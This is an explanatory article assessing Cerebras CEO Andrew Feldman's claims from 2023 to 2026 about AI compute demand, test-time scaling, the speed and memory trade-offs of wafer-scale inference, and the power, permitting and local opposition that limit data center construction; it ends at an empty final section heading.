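# Andrew Feldman on AI compute demand, scaling and the question of an AI bubble

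## Who Feldman is and how his demand forecasts changed from 2023 to 2025

Andrew Feldman is the co-founder and chief executive of Cerebras Systems, a company in Sunnyvale, California, that designs chips and computers for artificial intelligence. Cerebras is his fifth startup. He previously co-founded SeaMicro, an energy-efficient server maker later bought by the chip company AMD, according to Great Entrepreneurs' *Powering High-Performance AI* (2025). In interviews since 2023, he has made claims about how much compute (calculation and the hardware that supplies it) AI will need, whether more compute still improves models, and whether the investment in data centers makes sense.

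Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart, but Cerebras makes a single chip from each wafer. In the prospectus for its initial public offering in May, Cerebras (2026) said its processor has an area of 46,225 square millimeters, 58 times that of Nvidia's B200. Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and most AI runs on them. Cerebras sells computers built around its wafer-scale chip. It also rents them through a cloud service, where customers can pay by the month or by the token, the short piece of text that a language model reads and writes.

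These machines are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, so its cost rises with use.

Feldman profits if demand for AI hardware or inference grows. Cerebras earns nearly all its revenue, $510 million in 2025, from these and related services. After the offering, Feldman held 10.1 million shares, or 4.6 percent of the company. They were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price of $185, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options that make up a quarter of them.

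### Spring 2023: compute for building models

Feldman's 2023 argument was mostly about training. Nathan Labenz interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Chip Revolution with Andrew Feldman of Cerebras*, most likely in early May 2023, because Feldman mentions that Cerebras had released seven open-source GPT models five or six weeks before, and they came out at the end of March. He told Labenz that developers needed "obscene amounts of compute" because models had grown enormous and developers had learned that huge data sets improve them. Dozens of GPUs were no longer enough, he said, and a developer needed thousands or tens of thousands. Cerebras had linked 16 of its own machines into a supercomputer called Andromeda and trained its GPT models on it.

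Labenz asked whether a future Tesla might carry a giant chip, and Feldman thought not. Training requires storing a trillion tokens of data, which rules out a car or a phone. He called inference "an extremely data light problem". An image goes in and a label comes out, or a prompt goes in and a few thousand tokens come out, and a small device can often handle that.

He made an exception for chatbots. After training, a tiny chip can quickly classify what a self-driving car sees (child, dog, pile of leaves). ChatGPT has a much harder task because it generates its answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in before producing the next. Feldman said this took vastly more compute, pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI were already capping how much people could use it, and called it a big opportunity for big chips like his. When Labenz asked whether Cerebras would run models for customers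 as a managed service, he answered, "Not yet, but it's around the corner."

By "data light", Feldman was describing the traffic in and out of the model, not forecasting that inference would stay small. Two years later, in 20VC's *AI Chip Wars* (2025), an interview on Harry Stebbings's venture-capital podcast, he focused on the traffic inside the machine. To produce one word, a chip has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each therefore moves 140 gigabytes for every word it produces for a single user. The speed of that transfer, the memory bandwidth, limits how fast the answer appears. An operator can fetch the weights once and compute the next word for many users together, but no single user gets a faster answer that way. Cerebras raises the bandwidth by putting memory on the wafer, next to the calculating units. Both of Feldman's descriptions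 are correct, and the later one describes the problem that Cerebras's chip solves best.

His next long podcast appearance, No Priors' *The World's Largest AI Processor with Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman* (2023), came in September, during a GPU shortage. The episode's published topics include supercomputers, training, chip specialization and fine-tuning, but there is no heading for inference.

### August 2024: an inference product and a 40 percent share

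Cerebras launched its inference service on August 27, 2024, fifteen months after the "around the corner" remark. It charged 10 cents per million tokens for a small open model from Meta and 60 cents for a larger one. The company called inference the fastest-growing part of AI compute and said it made up about 40 percent of the total AI hardware market.

Sources disagree about what that 40 percent measures. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems throws down gauntlet to Nvidia* (2024) gives it as a share of AI workloads in the cloud. A month after the launch, Cerebras applied it to the "AI data center market" in the *Business* chapter of its first share prospectus. Stebbings later quoted it to Feldman as a share of Nvidia's revenue. Spending on hardware and the number of jobs running on it are different totals, so the same percentage is unlikely to fit all of them. It is fair to conclude that inference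 was already a large minority of the business by mid-2024, but the number is no use as a baseline for measuring later growth.

Feldman's company had added inference as a source of demand, but it still made its argument about training. In the same chapter, Cerebras wrote that the compute needed to train generative models had risen 40,000-fold in five years and that it expected models to keep growing.

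### March 2025: from novelty to daily use

In the Stebbings interview, published on March 24, 2025, Feldman said inference had taken off because the models became useful in late 2024, both to Silicon Valley and to people like his father and brothers. Until the middle of that year, he said, the industry had been making a novelty. He also admitted that Cerebras was the first of his five startups in which he had underestimated the market "by a lot". He was referring to his view in 2015, when the founders chose to work on AI. He had told Labenz much the same in 2023, but qualified it with "probably".

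Feldman retold this history in May 2026, just after the share offering, in No Priors' *The Story Behind Cerebras’ $63 Billion IPO* (2026). He said Cerebras had built an extremely fast machine and for years nobody cared. It sold perhaps a dozen systems of its first generation and about 300 of its second; he put the third in the tens of thousands. He argued that speed was worth little until people used AI every day at work. The founders' letter in the 2026 prospectus covers the same period under the heading "The Wrong Time".

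This admission is more believable because it is unflattering for a chief executive to volunteer. It also complicates the idea that he simply underestimated AI. He was right in 2015 that AI would use a great deal of compute. He underestimated the eventual demand, but he also had a product on sale years before there was a mass market for it.

Feldman's later account is simpler than the record, though. In 2023 he didn't seem to see AI as a novelty. He called the previous six months "a veritable revolution", recommended ChatGPT and the coding tool Replit, and told Labenz that Cerebras used Jasper, an AI writing product, for its brand voice. He also dates the turning point to the last quarter of 2024 in one interview and to 2025 in the other. Both dates fall shortly after Cerebras began offering an inference service. Some of the growth in its sales before then reflects a single buyer more than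 a broad change in habits. Stebbings said G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, accounted for 87 percent of revenue.

### The hundredfold forecast

Stebbings asked whether demand would be a hundred or a thousand times bigger in five years. "I think we're way over a hundred times bigger," Feldman quickly replied, but he gave no calculation. Cerebras was also trying to go public at the time. It had filed in September 2024 and did not withdraw that filing until October 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026).

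There is no known numerical forecast by Feldman from 2023, so this one cannot be compared with an earlier figure. Between the two interviews, his emphasis shifted from the demand for compute to build models to the demand for compute to use them, and his confidence also changed.

He did give Stebbings a way of thinking about the size of the market:

**inference demand = number of users × how often each one uses AI × compute per use**

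He said growth was "off the charts" because all three were rising at once. The factors multiply, so modest growth in each produces a large total. A hundredfold rise over five years means multiplying by about 2.5 each year, or doubling every nine months. If the three factors contributed equally, each would have to grow about 4.6-fold over the five years (4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6 is close to 100), or about 36 percent a year.

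An even split among users, frequency and compute per use is unlikely because the number of people is limited. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in September 2025, according to the 2026 prospectus, and 4.6 times that would be 3.2 billion weekly users for one product. If the number of users only triples, frequency and compute per use must each grow nearly sixfold to make up the difference.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on compute per use, which rises when a model reasons at length or works through a task as an agent. Cerebras's prospectus gives an illustrative comparison in which agents consume 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as a basic model. If every request moved from a single answer to the bottom of that range, token demand would rise a hundredfold with no new users. Nobody expects every request to change that way, but the comparison shows why a forecast like Feldman's is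 so large. His own engineers are a small example. In May 2026 he told No Priors that they had been spending less than $1,000 on tokens eight months earlier and were now at $25,000 or $30,000 (he did not say over what period). He said a few of them ran eight or ten agents around the clock, while most people in the company, himself included, were "limping along".

The formula is true by definition, just as a shop's takings equal customers times visits times spending per visit, so it doesn't show that any of the factors will grow. The factors also affect one another. A person who hands an agent an afternoon's work may send fewer requests, so that compute per use goes up while frequency goes down. The formula also leaves out price, and people would use less AI if each long answer cost them more. Cerebras used a somewhat different list in its 2024 prospectus (model size, user demand and time spent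 on inference), and two of those three items describe compute per use.

### A hundred times what?

Feldman never said what he was counting. It could be tokens, calculations, chips or dollars, and the choice matters a great deal.

Tokens are the easiest unit to count but the least uniform. On Cerebras's August 2024 price list, a token from the larger model cost six times as much as one from the smaller, so the compute needed for a given number of tokens can change severalfold when usage shifts between models. Calculations are closer to what a chip company means by demand, but the number of chips they require also depends on how fully each chip is used. In the same interview, Feldman said that GPUs doing inference use only 5 to 7 percent of their capacity. If he is right, the industry could do several times more work on the hardware it already has.

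Dollars give the smallest growth, as the company's own filings show. Cerebras has published two sets of market estimates, 19 months apart:

| Prospectus | What the estimate covers | Starting size | Later size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Training and inference, including software and expert services | $131 billion (2024) | $453 billion (2027) | 51% |
| April–May 2026 | Training infrastructure plus the part of inference open to Cerebras | $251 billion (2025) | $672 billion (2029) | 28% |
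| of which training | | $185 billion (2025) | $380 billion (2029) | 20% |
| of which inference | | $66 billion (2025) | $292 billion (2029) | 45% |

The growth rate nearly halved between the two estimates, but that doesn't necessarily mean Cerebras had become more cautious. The later estimate, which comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, leaves out software and services and starts from a higher base. The 2024 estimate implied a market of about $198 billion in 2025, while the 2026 estimate put it at $251 billion despite using a narrower definition. This gives some support to Feldman's remark about underestimating the market. The change of definition also explains why inference, at 26 percent of the 2025 total, looks smaller than the old 40 percent.

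Even the fastest growth rate in the table, 45 percent a year, comes to a factor of only 6.4 over five years, far below the hundredfold forecast. Both figures can be right only if the hundredfold refers to use and the price of a unit of inference falls by about 94 percent. That is plausible, since large price falls are common in computing. But an investor who took "a hundred times bigger" to mean revenue would have been badly misled.

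### How the forecast is doing

Feldman's five-year forecast runs to March 2030. If demand grew at a steady rate, it would have been about 1.7 times its starting level by October 2025 and would be close to five times that level now, in December 2026.

Token counts ran well ahead of that path at first. The 2026 prospectus cites Google's report that Gemini, its family of AI models, was serving 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025. Google had announced 480 trillion in May of that year and 980 trillion in July. The count therefore rose 2.7-fold in five months, when Feldman's path required a rise of about 1.5-fold. Growth slowed sharply, from a doubling between May and July to a rise of a third between July and October, but the slower rate is still about threefold a year. These figures cover only a few months of one company's own traffic, and they do not measure how much compute each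 token took. A hundredfold rise from the October level would be more than 500,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, from Google alone. People could not read that much, so most of the tokens would have to come from software working through intermediate steps.

Cerebras's own fast-inference cloud business nearly quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Cerebras*. That is also faster than 2.5-fold a year, though a small seller can grow quickly by taking business from larger ones. Cloud and other services brought in $126 million of the quarter's $180 million in revenue. Analysts surveyed by Visible Alpha (2026) expect the company's revenue to reach $19.7 billion by 2030, about 39 times the 2025 figure. So even a single fast-growing supplier is forecast to grow by much less than a hundredfold in dollars.

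In the same 2025 interview, Feldman also predicted that within a year or two most people in the US would deal with an AI every day, "whether they know it or not." He gave route-finding in a map program as an example, which makes the prediction easy to meet. A June 2025 Pew survey, which Cerebras quotes in its prospectus, found that 62 percent of American adults interacted with AI at least several times a week and 31 percent at least several times a day, so the prediction is roughly on course.

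Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most had been too low, which supports the direction of Feldman's forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record at prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The exception was the leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Feldman sells to that industry and shares its incentives, which weakens the support that Todd's findings give his number.

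## Scaling laws, test-time compute and cheaper inference

Most of the growth Feldman forecasts has to come from compute per use, so it matters whether extra compute keeps making AI better. He is much more confident that it will when the compute is spent on answering questions than when it is spent on building models.

### The pre-training law and the shortage of data

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Researchers measure how badly it predicts with a number called the loss. The loss falls along a smooth curve as they enlarge the model and the data, and a common way to write that curve is

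**loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other letters to experiments. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If both exponents are 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the middle term, and using ten times more data halves the last one. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so doing both takes about a hundred times the compute. The returns shrink predictably, which helped developers justify ever larger clusters of chips.

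When the data run out, the last term stops shrinking and a bigger model can reduce only the middle one. By late 2024 people in the industry were arguing over whether this had begun. In a June 2025 post, *The Cerebras Scaling Law*, Cerebras (2025) wrote that the recipe had started to plateau as developers exhausted internet-sized data sets. That account suits a company selling fast inference, and less than a year earlier Cerebras had told investors in its prospectus that models would keep growing.

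Models did keep growing. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek went from a model with 671 billion weights to one with 1.6 trillion, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026), a report by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a system meant to support models with more than 50 trillion weights. Companies probably wouldn't prepare for models this large if they thought greater size no longer brought worthwhile improvements, though size alone doesn't show how much each increase improved the results.

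In March 2025, Stebbings asked Feldman how scaling laws could be reaching a limit when algorithms had so much room to improve. Feldman granted that there was a debate about whether developers could find or make enough data for ever bigger models. He then said that o1, a model OpenAI introduced in September 2024, showed him that the scaling law was working, "certainly for inference". The heading above his answer in 20VC's newsletter (2025), "Why It Is BS That We Have Hit Scaling Laws", was stronger than anything he said in it.

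Stebbings said that many guests thought the field was already far along in compute, algorithms and data, and Feldman replied that they were wrong about all three. He expected almost all training data to be synthetic, or computer-generated, within five years. His examples were a flight simulator, where a pilot can practice engine failures, and a self-driving car's unprotected left turn in the snow.

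Both examples use a simulator built on known physics, so the synthetic data can be accurate. Ordinary text has no such simulator. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't check an invented essay on history in the same way. Feldman's examples make a good case for using synthetic data to fill gaps, but a weaker one for using it to replace most human writing.

### Why long answers strain memory

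The o1 model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. The compute a model uses while answering is called test-time compute, and Feldman said that the more of it you use, "the better answer you get". The model produces its reasoning one token at a time, so a better answer can mean a long wait.

How long depends on memory bandwidth, because the 70-billion-weight model in Feldman's example has to move 140 gigabytes for every token. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), an essay on how AI chips are changing, gives the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100 as 3.35 terabytes a second and describes it as the GPU most used for inference. That sets a ceiling for one user:

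**3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 140 gigabytes per token ≈ 24 tokens per second**

The model would not fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes, so an operator would split it between at least two chips. Two chips, each reading half the model at the same time, would roughly double the ceiling. Newer GPUs are faster. Cerebras advertises its latest wafer's bandwidth, 43 petabytes a second, as about 2,000 times that of Nvidia's Rubin. That implies roughly 22 terabytes a second for Rubin and a ceiling near 155 tokens a second.

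These are speeds for a single user. If 50 users shared each reading of the weights, the H100's total would rise to 1,200 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis compares the choice between serving many users at once and serving one user quickly to the choice between a bus and a Ferrari. The number of users who can share a machine is limited, because it must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, known as the KV cache.

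For the wafer in Cerebras's previous system, the CS-3, the same division gives 150,000 tokens a second. Real speeds are in the hundreds or low thousands, because once the weights arrive that fast, other delays limit the speed, such as passing results across the wafer or on to the next one.

That is still a large advantage, and buying more GPUs does not easily close the gap. *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, a SIGOPS article by the researchers behind a program called WaferLLM, compares an older Cerebras wafer with Nvidia A100s made with the same generation of chip technology. Running a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one A100 produced 78 tokens a second and eight together produced 260. Sixteen were slower than eight because the chips spent too long communicating. The wafer produced 2,700 tokens a second. For the same energy, it produced slightly fewer tokens than one A100 but 2.2 times as many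 as eight. But this model is small enough to fit on one wafer, which is the best case for Cerebras.

### The Cerebras Scaling Law

In its June 2025 post, Cerebras turned speed into a claim about intelligence. OpenAI had shown that more tokens give better answers, the company argued, and users will wait only so long, so "faster inference speed results in higher model intelligence". The arithmetic is simple:

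**tokens available = tokens per second × seconds the user will wait**

A user who waits ten seconds gets 1,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, or 15,000 on a machine 15 times faster. As evidence that the extra tokens improve results, Cerebras cited Alibaba's evaluations of its own Qwen3 model. Scores in science, coding and mathematics rose steadily with the number of reasoning tokens, in some cases by 40 percentage points.

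Users can use more tokens by waiting longer, so Cerebras is wrong to call speed "the only way" to do it. An answer of 15,000 tokens takes the same calculations on either machine, and the slower one finishes it in two and a half minutes. Feldman told Stebbings that people would wait another week for a cancer diagnosis that was 94 percent accurate instead of 93. He also said that price might matter more than speed for batch jobs, such as using one model to write training data for another. Stratechery expects this kind of work to become the largest part of the market, because nobody is waiting for an agent that works overnight.

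Running attempts in parallel also adds compute without requiring a faster stream. Fifteen attempts at 100 tokens a second produce the same 15,000 tokens in ten seconds, and then a vote or an automatic check picks the answer. GPUs are good at this because all the attempts can share each reading of the weights. Parallel attempts suit a math problem with a short answer better than a long program, where each step builds on the one before.

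Long chains of dependent steps are the best case for Cerebras, and the company has now published figures for them. In August 2026, OpenAI began previewing a faster version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times that of the standard service. Cerebras (2026) compared the two services on legal, financial and engineering tasks where their results matched in quality, and the Cerebras version finished 5.6 times faster. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, it finished successful work 6.9 times faster.

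Task completion sped up less than token generation, partly because an agent also waits for web pages to load and programs to run. If the model really generated tokens 14 times faster, these waits took up about 12 percent of the original time on the professional tasks.

This is good evidence that speed saves time. But Cerebras used the same model with the same reasoning settings and matched the tasks for quality, so the comparison could not show that speed improved the answers. A direct test would give both versions the same ten seconds and compare their scores. Sean Lie, the company's chief technology officer, was more careful in August 2026, when he said that a system 30 times faster has room for over ten times as much reasoning, checking or tool use in the same time.

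How well a model uses that room depends on the model and the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for cases where longer reasoning makes answers worse. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers designed five main tasks to bring the problem out and added 15 related to safety. For tasks scored by accuracy, they counted a decline only if it was larger than 2 percent and the confidence intervals did not overlap, and some combinations of model and task met that standard. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study shows that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

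*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found a similar problem and a partial fix in models that answer questions about sound. One baseline model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and another's fluctuated with no clear gain. The researchers then trained a model with rewards for the quality of its reasoning, and its accuracy rose with length to 76.5 percent. When they also penalized overthinking, accuracy reached 77.1 percent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, that takes under half a second, so a faster chip would have made almost no difference.

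Customers may want speed for its own sake. SemiAnalysis reported that many of its engineers refused to move from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to the newer 4.7 because the new model had no fast mode. Their choice is encouraging for Cerebras's sales, but they gave up some intelligence to get speed, and the Cerebras Scaling Law treats the two as one.

### When the model outgrows the wafer

The wafer's fast memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, while a current Nvidia GPU has 288 gigabytes of slower memory. Feldman's 140-gigabyte example is too big for one wafer, and Cerebras has spread a 70-billion-weight Llama model across four wafers. In May 2026 Stratechery argued that Cerebras's machines stop making much sense at their price once a larger model or a longer conversation needs more memory than the chip has.

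SemiAnalysis made the same objection in more detail that month. It collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most Cerebras accepted on its public service. Each long request needs a large KV cache, which has to share the chip's memory with the weights. New generations of chips no longer add much memory, because memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's second wafer had 40 gigabytes and its third had 44.

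Linking more wafers together is also difficult. A CS-3 wafer can exchange 150 gigabytes a second with the outside, a sixth of what one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can exchange with neighboring GPUs. A wafer consists of 84 identical sections, so to add connections at the edge, Cerebras would have to repeat them in every section, including those in the middle, where they would connect to nothing.

Cerebras addresses this by giving each wafer a few complete layers of the model. The weights stay in place, and only a small intermediate result passes from one wafer to the next. Days after these criticisms, the company announced that it was running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights, on about 20 CS-3 systems. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest cloud service and 23 times the median, according to VentureBeat's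 *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). In July, Feldman described his systems as "10, 15, 20, 30 times faster than GPUs", as SiliconANGLE's *Inference speed gives Cerebras edge in AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. For Kimi, the measured lead is within that range when compared with the median GPU service, but below it when compared with the fastest one.

Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol show that wafers can run very large models quickly, which leaves the question of cost. James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, told VentureBeat that Kimi was for enterprise customers only and that the company could not offer six other such models at the same time. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, another SemiAnalysis report, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model would need at least 20 systems to handle conversations of a million tokens.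 Serving 256 such requests at once would take about 40 systems, costing more than $20 million.

The CS-4 doubles the speed of each wafer but leaves its memory at 44 gigabytes. Cerebras advertises more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 10 trillion weights, but says in a note to its launch post that it extrapolated this figure from internal tests (Cerebras, 2026). A larger change is due in the CS-6, which will stack a denser type of memory on top of the wafer, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

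Cerebras has begun sharing inference work with GPUs, although Feldman had told Stebbings that the GPU's design was "not great for inference". GPUs are good at reading a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, while writing the answer takes bandwidth. In *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, Talpade (2026) wrote for the company in November that pairing its wafers with AMD's GPUs gave five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. According to Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, Cerebras announced a similar arrangement with Nvidia on December 1, and customers have started to use it.

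### Cheaper inference and a bigger market

Feldman also expects inference to become much cheaper. He told Stebbings that computers would improve, data centers would waste less power and algorithms would become more efficient. His main evidence was that GPUs doing inference run at 5 to 7 percent utilization; he called the rest of their capacity "wasted".

He gave no measurement, but the number is plausible. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a GPU generating text for one user does about two calculations for each byte it reads from memory, while the newest chips could do around 1,000 in that time. One user would keep 0.2 percent of the calculating units busy, and 25 to 35 simultaneous users would keep 5 to 7 percent busy, so the result depends on how many people the operator serves at once. The remaining units are waiting for memory that is already running at full speed, so they are not simply spare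 capacity.

To get more from the same chip, an operator has to share each read of the model's weights among more users or read less for each token. Feldman pointed to "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, it reads 16 gigabytes per token for a single user, compared with 140 gigabytes in Feldman's example of a much smaller model.

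DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply built model in January 2025, which led many people to wonder whether AI would need so many chips. Feldman called the work "a little boring" as invention but excellent as engineering, and he saw it as proof of how much engineering could still achieve. He said it showed that 200 smart people could build such a model without billions of dollars a year, though he thought DeepSeek had used more hardware than it admitted.

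Feldman did not think such savings would hurt chipmakers. He said that in 50 years of computing, making things cheaper and faster had never made the market smaller: "market always gets bigger, always." Stebbings connected this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century English economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Cheaper computing increases total spending only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose the price of a million tokens drops from $10 to $1. A software company that spent $1,000 a month on 100 million tokens starts using coding agents and now buys 3 billion. Its use grows thirtyfold while the price falls tenfold, so its bill triples to $3,000. Another company spent the same $1,000 on summarizing customer calls. It already summarizes most of its calls, so it makes the summaries more detailed and buys 500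 million tokens. Its use grows only fivefold, so its bill halves to $500.

Feldman's hundredfold forecast would pass this test easily, since spending would rise unless prices fell by more than 99 percent. But the forecast assumes the growth in use that has to be shown. His 50-year record covers the whole computing market over long periods, but a data center's owner has to repay its loans within years, and a market can grow while one supplier's sales shrink.

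Some of the recent growth has come from customers paying more per token. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for the fast mode of Opus 4.6, which was at most 2.5 times as fast. In April 2026, fast mode accounted for 80 percent of SemiAnalysis's own spending on AI, which peaked at an annual rate of $10 million. Cerebras is aiming at these customers. Wang said Cerebras would not try to match the price of services that run Kimi at 20 tokens a second.

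## Power, buildings and parts: what limits data centers

A Cerebras system generates no revenue until it is installed in a building with power and cooling. The builder needs a site, approval from local officials, a grid connection or a private power plant, heavy electrical equipment, electricians to install it, and then the chips. Much of this work can happen at once, but the data center can't open until the slowest part is finished. Since 2025, Feldman has complained about nearly every step.

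### Power in the wrong places

In March 2025, Stebbings asked on 20VC whether there was enough energy and data center space for the growth Feldman expected. Feldman said the US had plenty of power, "but it's in all the wrong places". There was power at Niagara, he said, but not where companies wanted to build and had good fiber-optic cable. In Silicon Valley, a builder had to deal with local government and "installed interests", and no national rule could override them. Texas, he said, had removed some of that burden and got a huge number of data centers built.

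Distance from users adds little delay. Light in a fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a request takes roughly five milliseconds to travel from New York City to Niagara Falls and back, while a long answer takes seconds to generate. A site near cheap power can therefore serve most users well, provided someone lays the cable. Feldman's examples support this. He said that TeraWulf and other Bitcoin-mining companies, along with Crusoe, had put computers beside low-cost power early on and were now leading some of the largest AI projects.

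Relaxed rules in Texas do not add capacity to the grid. The International Energy Agency found in November 2026 that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A builder in Texas may get a permit quickly and then wait years for a grid connection.

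The agency projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. Their average power use would rise from 55 gigawatts to 114, or about 16 percent a year. To meet Feldman's hundredfold growth in demand with about twice the electricity, data centers would have to get around 50 times as much computing from each kilowatt-hour, or somewhat less if AI takes a larger share of the total. But the agency also says slow grid connections and equipment shortages are limiting growth, so its projection partly reflects how much builders can finish, and customers might use more if it were available.

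A shortage of power helps Feldman's sales pitch. An operator with a fixed supply wants the chip that produces the most tokens per megawatt. In October 2025 he told SiliconANGLE (2025) that keeping data on one large chip and moving it less often means "we use less power", and in an interview with Investment Reports he said data centers want "more compute per unit of power". The evidence for his chip is mixed. In the WaferLLM tests, the wafer used less energy than a group of eight GPUs, but not less than one GPU alone. Cerebras also reports a gain from adding AMD's GPUs, which suggests that wafers alone are not the best use of scarce power.

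### Why towns object

Local opposition can stop a project that already has land, money and power. At the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference on December 7, 2026, Feldman put much of the blame for this opposition on people in his own industry, "particularly on the model side", who in his view should not be allowed to talk in public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*, reported his argument that people keep hearing AI will kill all jobs and might destroy humanity, and that a data center gives them something to point at when they can't point at AI itself.

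Feldman also blamed the first wave of builders, who he said had been worse at making friends in towns than the fracking industry. In March 2025, Stebbings had told him that Jonathan Ross of the rival chip company Groq considered many builders tourists. Feldman replied that there were some tourists but also many very knowledgeable builders. He was talking about their engineering then, so this doesn't contradict his later criticism of how they dealt with towns.

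The complaints Fortune (2026) described in May were mostly practical: rising local demand for electricity, heavy water use, noise, strained infrastructure, and tax breaks that shift the costs to residents. None of these depends on what a resident thinks of AI, and a steelworks with the same effects would also face opposition.

A Gallup survey gives Feldman's theory a little more support. It found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, a higher share than would oppose a nuclear plant or a gas facility. Gas plants are noisy and nuclear plants frighten people, so the extra opposition to data centers could come from dislike of AI. But it could also come entirely from worry about electricity bills, since data centers consume power rather than supply it.

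Fear for jobs probably plays some part in the backlash. A March 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Lost jobs and low social trust both came up when Jigar Shah, a former US energy official, discussed the backlash on the energy podcast Volts. But people can worry about their jobs without listening to the heads of AI companies, because many employers have named AI as the reason for layoffs. Feldman calls these layoffs mostly "AI-washed".

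Feldman gave a better explanation in May 2026, when he wrote to Business Insider that some companies had "tried to pawn off costs on the local community" and others had wasted resources (*Cerebras CEO says AI 'as an industry' has done a terrible job*, 2026). He recommended cooling systems that reuse their water and cited a plan by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as a model. Under that plan, Microsoft would pay enough to keep residents' electricity prices from rising, use less water, create jobs and support job training. The plan would do little good if frightening talk were the main cause of the opposition.

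In December, Feldman described a small Texas town where Cerebras is to be the tenant of a data center. He said he had called the mayor and offered to tell the builder to stay away if the town didn't want the project. The mayor answered, "Of course we want it." Feldman then asked the builder to put in a football field for the high school and to pay the school's power bill for ten years. The mayor supported the project before hearing about these gifts, so the story isn't evidence that gifts change minds, and the neighbors may not agree with the mayor.

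In March 2025, Feldman argued more broadly that an industry using so much power had a duty to "deliver exceptional value" to society, for example by finding cures for diseases. That is a reasonable standard for the industry as a whole, but it does little to answer objections at a town meeting, because a cure would benefit people everywhere while the noise and higher bills affect the people who live nearby.

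The claim that about 40 percent of approved data centers cannot go ahead because of community opposition is unreliable. It comes from the summary at the top of Huxiu's *AI数据中心永远不够用* (2026), a Chinese version of Feldman's May interview with Stebbings. The same summary misstates the cost of a new memory plant as $4 billion, while the interview text below it gives $40 billion. Business Insider's article on the interview also contains a 40 percent figure, but it refers to the share of existing and planned US data centers in some of the country's most water-stressed areas.

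### Turbines, switches and electricians

Shortages of equipment, electricians and power can delay a data center even after it is approved. In December, Feldman described a data center as four football fields of buildings with the power supply of a small city. It needs turbines or a large grid connection to supply electricity, and switches to route the current safely. He said suppliers of turbines and switches were backed up. Projects in Wyoming had run short of electricians and were flying them in from Denver. Naveen Rao, chief executive of the chip startup Unconventional AI, who was on stage with Feldman, added that even a finished building might not get power when its owner tries to turn it on.

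Feldman said he knew of no data center project in the industry that was running on time. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, agrees that there are delays and cancellations. It followed a permit dispute at an Oracle project and long delays at a New Jersey site for Nebius, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips). It also identified delays at the developer Core Scientific before CoreWeave, the neocloud waiting for the space, reported its third-quarter results in November 2025. CoreWeave lowered its guidance despite having $56 billion in contracted revenue (Gerut, 2025, *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*).

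But SemiAnalysis also found that other CoreWeave data centers were on schedule. It used them to predict that the company would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, which matched CoreWeave's own guidance. This finding makes Feldman's "none on time" look like an exaggeration, and a convenient one for a chief executive who was explaining his own company's delays. It doesn't quite refute him, because it predates his remark and projects can slip in their last months.

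### Fabs, memory and the final limit

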